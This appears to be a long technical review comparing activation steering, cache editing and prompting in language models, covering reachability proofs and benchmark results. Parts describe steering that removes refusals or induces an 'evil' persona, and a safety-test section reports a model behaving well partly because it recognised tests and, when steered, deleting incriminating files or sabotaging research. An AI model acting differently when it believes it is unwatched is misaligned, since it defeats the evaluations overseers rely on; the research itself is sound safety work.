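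The proof also assumes that, within either the positive or the negative set, the prompts never all have the same token at the same position. This is probably false for some practical contrast sets, although the researchers consider it true of all of them. Chat models receive prompts inside a template, which usually gives every prompt the same first and last tokens. This may not matter much, because the step of the proof that compares final tokens fails only if all the positive prompts end in one token and all the negative prompts in another, such as "yes" and "no".

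Finally, someone could choose a vector that makes the steered activation match another prompt's activation at one token. Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations will almost surely differ at the next token. Steering adds the same vector at every token, so a complete match would require the two texts' unsteered activations to differ by exactly that vector at every position.

These theorems apply to a constant vector. Adding a different vector at each token could reproduce the states of any prompt exactly, and *Steer Like the LLM (2026)* describes prompting as this kind of intervention.

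### What changes with finite precision

Computers don't store real numbers exactly. Many programs use 16 bits for each entry of an activation, so an activation in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 2,048 entries, takes 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so choosing 2,000 tokens takes about 34,000. There are therefore more prompts of that length than possible activations. Some long prompts must share a final activation, and we can no longer show that an activation is unreachable just by counting prompts.

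A counting argument still applies to the activations of a whole answer. A prompt of up to 128,000 tokens can carry about 2.2 million bits, roughly as many as it takes to specify the activations of 66 tokens at one layer. For longer answers, most possible sequences of activations must therefore be unreachable with such a prompt, even at 16-bit precision. This doesn't prove that any particular steered sequence is unreachable.

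Experiments at low precision haven't found collisions either. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with weights stored at 4 or 8 bits per number. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness (2025)* reports none in Llama 3 and Qwen models after rounding the activations to 8 bits. But collisions are unavoidable in a large enough set of prompts, and these tests covered a tiny fraction of such a set. Mishra and colleagues leave finite precision out of their theory, though they got similar results in experiments with a 4-bit version of Llama.

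### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues used the chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They tested two steering vectors, with ten prompts for each. Subtracting the first makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and adding the second makes it answer in the style of an evil character. They used the evil vector at strength 2 in Qwen but at strength 1 in the other two models, which produced garbage at 2.

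Nobody can try every prompt, so the researchers first used SipIt, an algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues designed to recover a text from its activations. SipIt needs the activation of every token at one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one produces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. This works because the causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting earlier activations. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, SipIt needs at most 2.56 million trials, whereas trying every possible 20-token text would take 128,000 to the power of 20. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, in 28 seconds on average. It was this fast because it used gradients to decide which tokens to try first, whereas trying them in random order took more than an hour.

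Mishra and colleagues used SipIt to recover the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. With steered activations, SipIt failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they picked the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they usually got the original prompt back, sometimes with a few tokens changed. Without steering, the model gave its usual kind of answer to that prompt.

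The failure at the first token adds little to the proof. At that position, SipIt compares the steered activation with about 128,000 others in Llama, one for each token that could begin the text. Random noise of the same size would fail this test too. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, so it can't find one with extra text in front.

The original prompt stayed nearest even at high strengths, which is more surprising. This can happen if the steering vector is at right angles to the differences between tokens. Suppose the original token's activation is (0, 0), another token's is (0, 5), and steering adds (10, 0). The steered activation has moved twice the distance between the two tokens, but it is 10 away from the original and 11.2 away from the other. Increasing the strength never makes the other token nearer than the original. The result therefore suggests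 that changing a single token moves the activation very little in the direction of the refusal or evil vector. This seems plausible, because whether a model refuses usually depends on the whole request.

The second search allowed longer prompts. The researchers put between 1 and 64 worked examples before the test request. Each example paired a request that the model would normally refuse with the steered model's answer. Through in-context learning, models can pick up a pattern from such examples without any training. The researchers also appended the steered answer to the test request so that they could compare activations on the same text. They then measured how far the natural activations with the examples were from the steered activations without them.

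In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew with the number of examples. Yet with 32 or 64 examples the model refused much less often, so it behaved more like the steered model even though its activations were further from the steered ones. In the other models and the 4-bit Llama, the distance rose only slightly.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector work through different mechanisms. That may be right, but this distance isn't a good test of it, because a long series of examples changes the activations in many ways that have nothing to do with refusal. Suppose steering moves an activation 5 units in the steering direction, while the examples move it 3 units in that direction and 6 units at right angles to it. The examples have produced 60% of the movement that steering did in the steering direction, yet the distance between the two results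 is 6.3, which is more than the 5 it would be without any examples. Measuring only the movement in the steering direction would be a fairer test.

The behaviour may also be less similar than the refusal rates suggest. The researchers counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. Answers that wander off topic therefore count as successes, including one of their sample answers with 64 examples.

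The researchers also tried three other methods in small preliminary tests. First, they used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve the output. The prompts it produced were typically instructions to repeat part of the steered answer. Second, they showed Llama the steered answer and told the model to copy it. Third, they trained a soft prompt of 1 to 15 vectors, called soft tokens, to go in front of the text.

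| Input to the unsteered model | Output like the steered one? | Activations match? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest prompt, token by token | No | No |
| 32 or 64 examples (Llama) | Fewer refusals | No |
| Prompt written by GEPA | No | No |
| Instruction to copy the steered answer (Llama) | Yes, word for word | No |
| Trained soft tokens | No | No |

### Unreachable states and reachable behaviour

The copying test is small, but it shows directly that a model can write the same text from a different state. Mishra and colleagues overstate their result when they write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". Their theorems establish only that no real prompt produces the steered model's activations.

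A prompt can produce the same output as steering without reproducing the steered state, because many states lead to the same next token. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of final activations into regions according to the most likely next token. In a small Qwen model, the final activation for "The quick brown fox" lies in the region for "jumps". If the model always picks the most likely token, any prompt whose final activation falls in that region will give "jumps" next. Similarly, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for five traits in two models, vectors pointing in clearly different directions had indistinguishable effects on behaviour.

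There are texts that a model can't produce from any prompt, but they are mostly unlike steered answers. Meyer and colleagues prove this by counting. Suppose a prompt consists of *m* vectors with *d* entries each, all within a radius *R*, and the model can't distinguish values closer together than ε. Then it can produce at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2R}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different outputs. The number of possible texts of *n* tokens is $|\mathcal{V}|^{n}$, which grows exponentially with *n*. Beyond a certain length, almost all texts are therefore out of reach, and this length grows in proportion to *m*.

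The researchers tested this by training up to five soft tokens and checking whether they could make a model reproduce a target text exactly. The model nearly always succeeded up to a critical text length, beyond which the success rate dropped sharply. This length was greater for passages from books than for random strings of tokens. Since soft tokens can take values that real tokens can't, the limits also apply to text prompts. Steered answers are usually ordinary prose of moderate length, and the test shows that at least some such answers are reachable.

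Copying reproduces behaviour only if the user already has the answer. It is more useful to ask whether one fixed prompt could make a model respond to many different questions as the steered model would. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some sets of questions, no model with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers using text prompts of limited length. For example, if 200 questions have answers of one token each, there are $|\mathcal{V}|^{200}$ possible lists of answers but only $|\mathcal{V}|^{100}$ prompts of 100 tokens. Each prompt gives only one list of most likely answers, so these prompts cannot produce every list.

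Steering has the same kind of limit. There are about as many possible vectors of 2,048 16-bit numbers as there are possible prompts of 1,930 tokens, so counting gives us no reason to expect a wider range of behaviour from a steering vector than from a long prompt. We have to compare them by experiment. In Bas and Novak's comparison, a one-line prompt nearly matched steering on some groups of behaviours and beat it on others. These results are average trait scores, so steering could still produce some particular behaviour that no prompt does.

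Failed searches can't settle the question either. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, so no known method is fast in every case. GEPA may have failed because no suitable prompt exists, or because it didn't find one.

### Distance from natural states

Almost any change to an activation, however small, produces a state that no prompt can reach. Adding 0.000001 to one entry is enough, though this shouldn't noticeably change the model's behaviour. Adding a random vector of the same length as a steering vector also produces an unreachable state, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that random noise of that size barely changed a model's answers. So the fact that steered states are unreachable can't explain why steering works.

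Even ordinary use of a model can produce activations that don't exactly match those of any prompt run on its own, because processing several texts together slightly changes the rounding errors. Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt this way to save time, so they had to accept approximate matches. They counted a token as a match if its distance from the target was about a tenth of the next closest token's.

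Knowing how far a steered state is from the nearest reachable one would be more useful. We could call a state reachable to within ε if some prompt's activation lies at most ε away. Almost no steered state qualifies if ε is zero, and all of them do if it is large enough. The researchers leave approximate reachability to future work.

Their experiments suggest that ordinary distance between activations won't be enough for this test. In Llama, the prompt whose activations were nearest to the steered ones was usually the original prompt, which gave unsteered answers. Prompts with many examples were further away but made the model behave more like the steered model. Evidently, a small change to the activations in one direction can affect behaviour more than a large change in another.

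*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior (2026)* measures closeness differently, by fitting a curved surface to a model's natural activations. It used test questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" If the activations for the seven days lay on a ring, a straight line from Monday to Friday would cut through the middle, where no natural activations lie. Ordinary steering did take paths far from the fitted surface, while steering along the surface gave outputs more like those of the unedited model. Leaving the surface might also partly explain why strong steering makes text incoherent. But days of the week have an unusually simple structure, and fitting a surface for something like refusal may be much harder.

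The same questions arise when researchers edit keys and values in the cache, since the edited entries needn't correspond to any text.

### What steering shows in a safety test

AI companies already use steering in safety tests. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 artificial scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. The model took no misaligned actions, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

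The researchers therefore steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to this recognition. Four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many directions. Researchers can label each direction by looking at the texts where it is active.

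Steering away from any of the 14 made the model mention testing less often. Steering away from some of them also made it start misbehaving, in up to 8–9% of the scenarios. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random directions from the autoencoder at the same strength and found no misaligned actions. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

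In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to at most a few, but in scenarios about financial crime the number stayed at zero.

The random directions used as a control also put the model into states that almost certainly no text produces, so the misbehaviour can't simply come from being in an unreachable state. The result supports Anthropic's conclusion that recognising a test contributes to the model's good behaviour.

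The 8–9% rate under steering may differ from how often the model would misbehave in a scenario it took to be real, because such a scenario would change its activations in other ways than subtracting a fixed vector does. Anthropic also suggests that steering may have somewhat damaged the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it in its answer, which Anthropic notes is unusual when models misbehave without steering. To estimate the real rate, testers would need scenarios that the unsteered model doesn't recognise as tests.

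The risk of misuse depends on what access people have. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can edit its activations, so a steering attack that works is a direct risk for open-weight models. If users can only send text, the same attack doesn't show whether they could get the same behaviour. Even if no prompt reaches the steered state, some prompt might produce the behaviour from a different state. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks (2025)* points out that a model that can't produce every possible output might still produce every harmful one from some input.

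Tests with text alone have a similar limit. Steering may still work on a model that resists every prompt in a test, and a prompt that works doesn't show that a particular steering vector would. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend that safety benchmarks report prompting and steering results separately instead of combining them into a single score.

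## Steering that is trained to imitate a prompt

An instruction in a prompt also works by changing the model's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte measured this change and found that a constant steering vector copies it poorly, so they trained a more flexible method to copy it better. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) instead link prompting and steering through their effects on behaviour, using one formula for how the two combine. Both results seem to conflict with the proof that no text can produce a steered state.

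### What an instruction does to later tokens

To measure the effect of an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, Heyman and Vandeputte have the model write an answer with the instruction in the prompt. They then run the model over this answer twice, with and without the instruction, and take the difference between the two sets of activations at each token. Since the answer is the same both times, any difference comes from the instruction.

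In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. It tended to be large at sentence boundaries and at points where a flattering answer could branch off from an ordinary one. Steering with a constant vector applies the same change at every token.

A constant shift is still a reasonable first approximation. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images with two different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?". They then fitted increasingly flexible rules for turning the activations at the prompt's last token under one question into those under the other. Adding one fixed vector explained more of the change than any of the later refinements.

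But adding a fixed vector moves every text's activation by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same. If a happy and a sad story about careers have similar activations under the question about topic, no fixed vector can separate them. The researchers needed an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix before adding a vector, to nearly reproduce the grouping under the second question. When they put the converted activations back into the model, the fixed vector improved the model's answers to the second question, and the more flexible rules improved them further. Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied many texts at one token position, and Heyman and Vandeputte studied the tokens within an answer. In both cases, the right change depended on the activation being changed.

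### A coefficient for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte call their method Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). It keeps one steering vector per layer, but calculates how much of it to add from the token's own activation *a*:

$$a' = a + \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot a+b)\,z$$

Here *z* is the steering vector, and *w* (another vector) and *b* (a number) determine the coefficient. Training sets all three. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the method can apply no steering to a token. The user still controls the overall steering strength λ.

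Suppose *z* is (2, 0, 0), *w* is (0, 1, 0), *b* is −1 and λ is 1. A token with activation (1, 2, 1) gets a coefficient of 2 − 1 = 1, and its activation becomes (3, 2, 1). A token with activation (1, 0.5, 1) gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so its activation doesn't change.

A token's activation plausibly predicts how strongly an instruction affects it, because the model computes the token's query from that activation, and how much the token attends to the instruction depends on the query. *w* can therefore play a role similar to a key.

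The researchers tried two training objectives. The first minimises the mean squared error between the steered activations and the ones that the instruction produces, over the same answer:

$$L=\sum_{\ell}\mathrm{MSE}\left(a_{\ell}^{\text{steered}},\,a_{\ell}^{\text{prompted}}\right)$$

If PSR steers a single layer, the sum covers that layer and all later ones. If it steers every layer, the sum covers them all, and training adjusts all the layers' vectors together. The second objective maximises the probability of the answer the model wrote when given the instruction, without using the activations. In most experiments, a small penalty also kept the coefficients from all becoming zero.

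For each persona, the researchers combined 20 questions with five instructions and sampled ten answers to each combination. They discarded answers that an AI judge rated as incoherent or lacking the trait. PSR therefore learns only from cases where the instruction worked, so it could do better on average than the prompt it imitates.

### Personas and formats

The first test covered three personas: evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as those produced by prompting, then compared the trait scores out of 100. All the steering methods in this table except difference of means were trained to match activations.

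| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When only one layer was steered, token-specific coefficients added 9 to 25 points. Steering every layer made a bigger difference, and constant vectors then did about as well as PSR, so steering toward a persona doesn't require a strength that varies by token. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of a constant vector to the tokens where a prompt would have acted.

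It matters much more for formats. The test was IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check, such as writing in lowercase or in JSON. Here the steering methods were trained to make the answer the model gives when prompted more likely. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the format, averaged over 12 types of instruction.

| Method | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
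|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

A constant vector at one layer did almost nothing in three of the models. Many formats require specific output at particular tokens, such as a bracket at the start of a JSON answer, and a vector that pushes every token equally can't do this well. The same limitation may explain why Bas and Novak had trouble steering a model to write in capital letters. It is still unknown whether token-specific coefficients would also help with the public figures in their study, such as Marie Curie.

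The one-layer version of PSR followed only 22% to 48% of format instructions when it was trained to match the activations the prompt produces, compared with 55% to 66% when it was trained on the answers. For several types of instruction, the error in the activations hardly fell during training. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that these instructions change the activations in more ways than a single direction can capture.

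Five of the 12 instruction types contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write, which a single fixed vector can't supply. Without those five, PSR at all layers beat the prompt in three of the four models. Phi-3 Mini followed 78.8% of the instructions with PSR and 67.6% with the prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, the prompt did better, at 85.4% against 78.1%. Combining the prompt with one-layer PSR worked better than the prompt alone in all four models, reaching 83% to 93% on all 12 types, though the answers were somewhat less coherent.

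On AxBench, which tests 500 concepts per model, PSR at all layers scored 0.871 out of 2 with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting. The steered answers expressed the concept more strongly but were less relevant to the question (1.43 against 1.76). With the larger Gemma 2 9B, the overall scores were closer, at 1.120 for PSR and 1.075 for prompting. PSR can't yet replace prompting in general because it handles single instructions and not whole system prompts, as Heyman and Vandeputte point out.

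### How close the imitation comes

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the distance between the steered and prompted activations, as a fraction of the change that the prompt makes. A score of 0 means the two match exactly, and a score of 1 means the steered activations are no closer to the prompted ones than unsteered activations are.

For sophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, PSR applied at all layers and trained to match activations imitated the prompt best. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than those from paraphrases of the instruction were. The distance between two wordings of the same request could therefore be a practical choice for ε, the distance allowed in approximate reachability. By that standard, these steered states are reachable from about layer 10.

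Part of this closeness is expected, however. Training used all five instructions, so PSR learned something like the average of their effects, and an average is usually closer to each point than the points are to one another. The test also used answers that the model had written with the instruction in its prompt. When the steered model writes its own answer, its activations could drift further from any prompted state.

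Steering a single layer imitated the prompt much less closely. At that layer, the error rose above 1, so the activations were further from the prompted ones than with no steering. In later layers, the error fell below 1.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, for one attention head with everything else held fixed, changing the activation of one existing token can exactly match the effect on the head's output of adding a token to the prompt. The proof requires that some change to the activation can alter the token's attention score without altering its value vector.

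In the "green tea is" example, suppose the text contains only "green" and "is", and we want the output that the head would give if "tea" were there too, which is (7.6, 3.3). We can change the value of "green" to (7.3, 2.7), a weighted average of the values of "green" and "tea", and raise the score of "green" from 2 to about 2.3, so that it receives the combined weight of both words. The head then gives exactly the output we want.

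A later token with a different query might weight "green" and "tea" in a different ratio, which would make the combined entry wrong. Zhu and Zhu prove that the match holds for a limited set of queries. In OLMo 3 7B, this set shrank as they added prompt tokens or steered more positions, and the errors tended to grow. They don't claim that steering and prompting are equivalent when a model generates text freely.

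Because a prompt acts only at the start, they also tried steering only briefly. In tests on four models and five tasks, they steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there. This often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' accuracy. It even affected the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. The experiments don't show whether this influence travelled through the altered internal states or through the words already written.

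### Steering as a prior, examples as evidence

Bigelow and colleagues study how steering combines with examples in the prompt (in-context learning). They describe the model as estimating the probability that a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, applies. In Bayesian statistics, such an estimate combines the evidence with a prior, the probability before seeing any evidence. The two add up when expressed in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the concept applies to the probability that it doesn't.

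Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the answer that fits the persona, λ the steering strength and *N* the number of examples. The formula is then:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+a\lambda+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The number *b* is the log odds with no steering and no examples, *a* sets the effect of steering, and γ sets the effect of the examples. If α were zero, every example would add the same amount of evidence. Earlier work found that language models gain less from each additional example, which corresponds to an α between 0 and 1.

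The steering term relies on the assumption that the model represents the concept as a direction in its activations. Adding λ times that direction should then change the log odds by the same amount whatever the input. Bigelow and colleagues therefore interpret steering as a change in the prior. The formula doesn't establish this interpretation, because a fixed amount of extra evidence would change the log odds in the same way.

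Suppose *b* = −6, *a* = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples. These invented values give the following log odds and probabilities:

| Examples | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 (0.2%) | −4 (2%) | −2 (12%) |
| 16 | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) |
| 36 | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) | 4 (98%) |

With 16 examples, raising the strength from 0 to 2 takes the probability from 12% to 88%. With no examples, the same increase takes it only from 0.2% to 12%, although the log odds rise by 4 in both cases. Behaviour can thus shift suddenly while the underlying quantity changes steadily. The formula also predicts where the shift happens, by solving for the number of examples that makes the log odds zero:

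$$N^{*}=\left(-\frac{b+a\lambda}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the example, this crossover happens at 36 examples without steering, 16 with a steering strength of 1, and 64 with a strength of −1.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements. The target personas included psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general tendency to say "yes" couldn't explain the results. The researchers gave the model up to 128 examples and steered it with CAA vectors at layer 12. They fitted the formula's four constants separately for each persona, then predicted the model's average answers at steering strengths left out of the fit.

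The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, averaged over five personas, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The formula also did well in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where the crossover correlations were 0.91 and 0.97. It did well too in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

The crossover is a harder test than the overall correlation, because many combinations of steering and examples give probabilities near 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Even so, most of the left-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and the fit covered every number of examples. In addition, the formula describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, not the response to a particular prompt.

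The formula fails when steering is too strong. The usable range ended at a strength of about 1.5 for some personas and about 3 for others. Beyond that, the probability of the fitting answer moved towards 50% even with many examples, although the formula predicts almost 100% in that case. In Phi-4 Mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

### The same behaviour from different states

Mishra and colleagues call this account a "useful abstraction", but they object that steering and examples aren't the same mechanism, because there may be no set of examples that reproduces the steered activations. The formula can hold without such a set, because very different activations can have the same log odds. In the case above, 36 examples without steering and 16 examples with a steering strength of 1 both give a probability of 50%, but the formula doesn't imply that their activations match.

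Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a case in which the two clearly differ. They gave a Llama model ten English words with their Spanish translations, then a new word to translate. In a second prompt, they shuffled the translations so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding a function vector to the activations under the shuffled prompt made the correct answer much more likely. They ran the same test on a Qwen model, asking it to put verbs into the past tense.

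The function vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. For comparison, Shih and colleagues copied the correct prompt's activations into the last token at the steered layer and every later one. Steering achieved 82% of the effect of this copying in Llama and 54% in Qwen. Shrinking the vector to the length of the typical difference produced less than 2% of the effect, and so did copying the correct prompt's activation at the steered layer alone. In these two models, steering evidently didn't work by recreating the model's natural state at that layer. They tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

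Other edits do change a state that the model later uses. In a separate experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep track of a position through a series of moves. They then edited the model's internal record of the current position without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited position in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

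PSR doesn't contradict the theorems of Mishra and colleagues either, because it doesn't add a constant vector and only comes close to the prompted activations. Its closeness is also consistent with their finding that examples moved activations further from the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues used an ordinary steering vector at one layer, and in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, steering a single layer also moved the activations at that layer away from the prompted state.

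Mishra and colleagues make the broader claim that no real prompt produces a steered model's behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues' experiments are evidence against this, because with enough examples in the prompt, the model gave persona answers about as often as it did when steered. The answers to individual questions could still differ, even if the averages are equal.

The two groups also disagree about mechanism. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that steering and examples share a common Bayesian mechanism, but a good fit to yes-or-no answers can't establish that. Their theory also implies that examples should move the activations along the steering direction, and farther as the evidence grows. Researchers could test this by checking whether movement in that direction predicts how the model's answers change as examples are added.

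## Editing the cache once to induce step-by-step reasoning

Most of the methods described so far change a model's activations again for every token it generates. Belitsky and colleagues let the model process the prompt, edit the cached entry of one token, and then let the model generate its whole answer without further edits. They wanted small models to reason step by step before answering, which is usually done by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The edit made most answers much longer and more explicit but improved accuracy only a little.

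### From worked examples to an edited entry

Each contrastive pair consists of two prompts with the same examples and final question. The examples in the positive prompt show the reasoning and then the answer, while those in the negative prompt show only the answer. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning after seeing the correct answers. For most tests, the researchers used 100 to 400 pairs with 5 to 12 examples in each prompt, and picked examples that resembled the final question.

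Both prompts end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the last token is often a line break. By this point the model has processed all the examples, and the researchers think of the last token as a place where it gathers information about the prompt. They record this token's key and value in every layer and average the differences over all *N* pairs:

$$S^{k}_{\ell}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(k^{+}_{\ell,i}-k^{-}_{\ell,i}\right),\qquad S^{v}_{\ell}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v^{+}_{\ell,i}-v^{-}_{\ell,i}\right)$$

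To steer the model on a new question, they fill the cache as usual and then change one token's entry in every layer $\ell$:

$$k^{*}_{\ell}=k_{\ell}+c^{k}S^{k}_{\ell},\qquad v^{*}_{\ell}=v_{\ell}+c^{v}S^{v}_{\ell}$$

The numbers $c^k$ and $c^v$ are the steering strengths for the key and the value. The researchers hope the edit carries over the style of the worked examples, which the new prompt does not contain.

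For most datasets, the edit worked best on the token the vectors came from, which here is the final line break of the chat template. But the model predicts the first word of its answer from that token's activation, and the prediction is already done by the time the token has an entry in the cache. The edit could therefore only affect the answer from the second word on.

Belitsky and colleagues solve this by appending a neutral token to the prompt, such as another line break or a space. They edit the cache entry for the original line break before the model processes the neutral token. The neutral token then attends to the edited entry, so the edit can affect even the first word the model generates.

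### Accuracy on four benchmarks

The main tests ran six models, with 360 million to 8 billion weights, on four benchmarks. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA and PIQA test everyday knowledge. The researchers compared cache steering to no intervention, to the "step by step" prompt, and to CAA, which added a vector to every new token at one middle layer.

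The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six models, when each model always picked its most likely next token.

| Benchmark | No intervention | Reasoning prompt | Activation steering | Cache steering | Cache steering and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.9 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K | 49.1 | 50.9 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
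| PIQA | 65.9 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| All four | 57.7 | 59.1 | 57.9 | 59.0 | 59.8 |

On average, cache steering did about as well as adding a one-sentence reasoning prompt. It beat no intervention in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, activation steering in 19, and the reasoning prompt in 13. Combining the prompt with cache steering gave the best overall average.

Cache steering raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 74.32% to 79.27%, or 58 more correct answers out of 1,172. The prompt reached 77.13% and activation steering 74.23%. On GSM8K, cache steering lowered the model's accuracy from 68.54% to 67.17%, or 18 fewer correct answers out of 1,319, while the prompt raised it to 71.57%.

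Many of the other differences are only a point or two, which is hard to tell from chance on benchmarks of this size. The results were also weaker when the models sampled words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. With five samples per question, cache steering beat no intervention in 14 of the 24 combinations, but on GSM8K it did so for only one of the six models.

I would also be careful with the comparison between methods.

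The researchers tuned the cache edit for each model and benchmark, including its strengths and the number of pairs and examples, but used one fixed sentence for the prompt. For activation steering, they tried only three strengths at a few middle layers and kept the number of pairs and examples fixed. Cache steering changes a single cached entry in every layer, while activation steering changes the residual stream at one layer for every new token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that steering all layers instead of one made a large difference, so the number of layers could explain part of cache steering's advantage.

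### More reasoning without many more correct answers

The edit changed the length of answers much more than their accuracy. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 160 tokens per answer without intervention, 181 with the reasoning prompt and 285 with cache steering. On CommonsenseQA, Phi-4 Mini's answers grew from 62 tokens to 443, while its accuracy went from 69.78% to 70.00%.

On ARC-Challenge, steering lengthened the answers of SmolLM2, the smallest model, from 22 tokens to 315, but raised its accuracy only from 24.32% to 27.13%. Guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right, since most have four options. Writing a longer answer doesn't help a model much when it lacks the knowledge to answer the question.

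Longer reasoning can also make a model miss a question it would otherwise get right. One question was how the invention of the windshield wiper most likely helped people. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B correctly chose the option about safer driving in bad weather. The steered model first mentioned visibility in the rain, then wrote that wipers reduced the time drivers spent stopping and starting, and chose the option that wipers kept people from driving too fast.

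Unlike on the other benchmarks, steering barely lengthened responses on GSM8K, where Llama 3.2 3B wrote 171 tokens without it and 179 with it. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that the models have already trained on this benchmark and reason through its problems without being asked. This would also explain why steering hardly changed the average accuracy.

### An edit made mostly to values

The method includes a formula for editing keys, but the researchers set the key strength to zero for nearly all the results in the main comparison. One exception was Qwen2 0.5B on CommonsenseQA, where it was 0.2. The value strengths ranged from 1 to 3 on GSM8K and from 4 to 10 on the other benchmarks. The main results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of editing keys. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) later presented value-only steering as a separate method.

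The evidence for editing keys comes from a smaller test with Llama 3.2 1B on ARC-Challenge. The researchers varied the key strength from 0 to 0.4, and accuracy peaked at 56.4% with a strength of 0.3. Varying the value strength instead gave a peak of 55.0% at around 6. So a small key edit didn't ruin the model's answers and may have improved them slightly. Because the researchers edited only one token, at a fixed place in the chat template, they also avoided some of the problems position encoding causes when many keys change at once.

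Belitsky and colleagues describe accuracy as stable across these settings. The changes were small, but so was the benefit, so a poor choice of settings could cancel the whole gain without making the model break down. This model scored 53.67% without intervention. With intervention, it scored 55.8% when each contrastive prompt had one worked example and 52.4% when each had three. Its accuracy fell below 52% at value strengths above 8.

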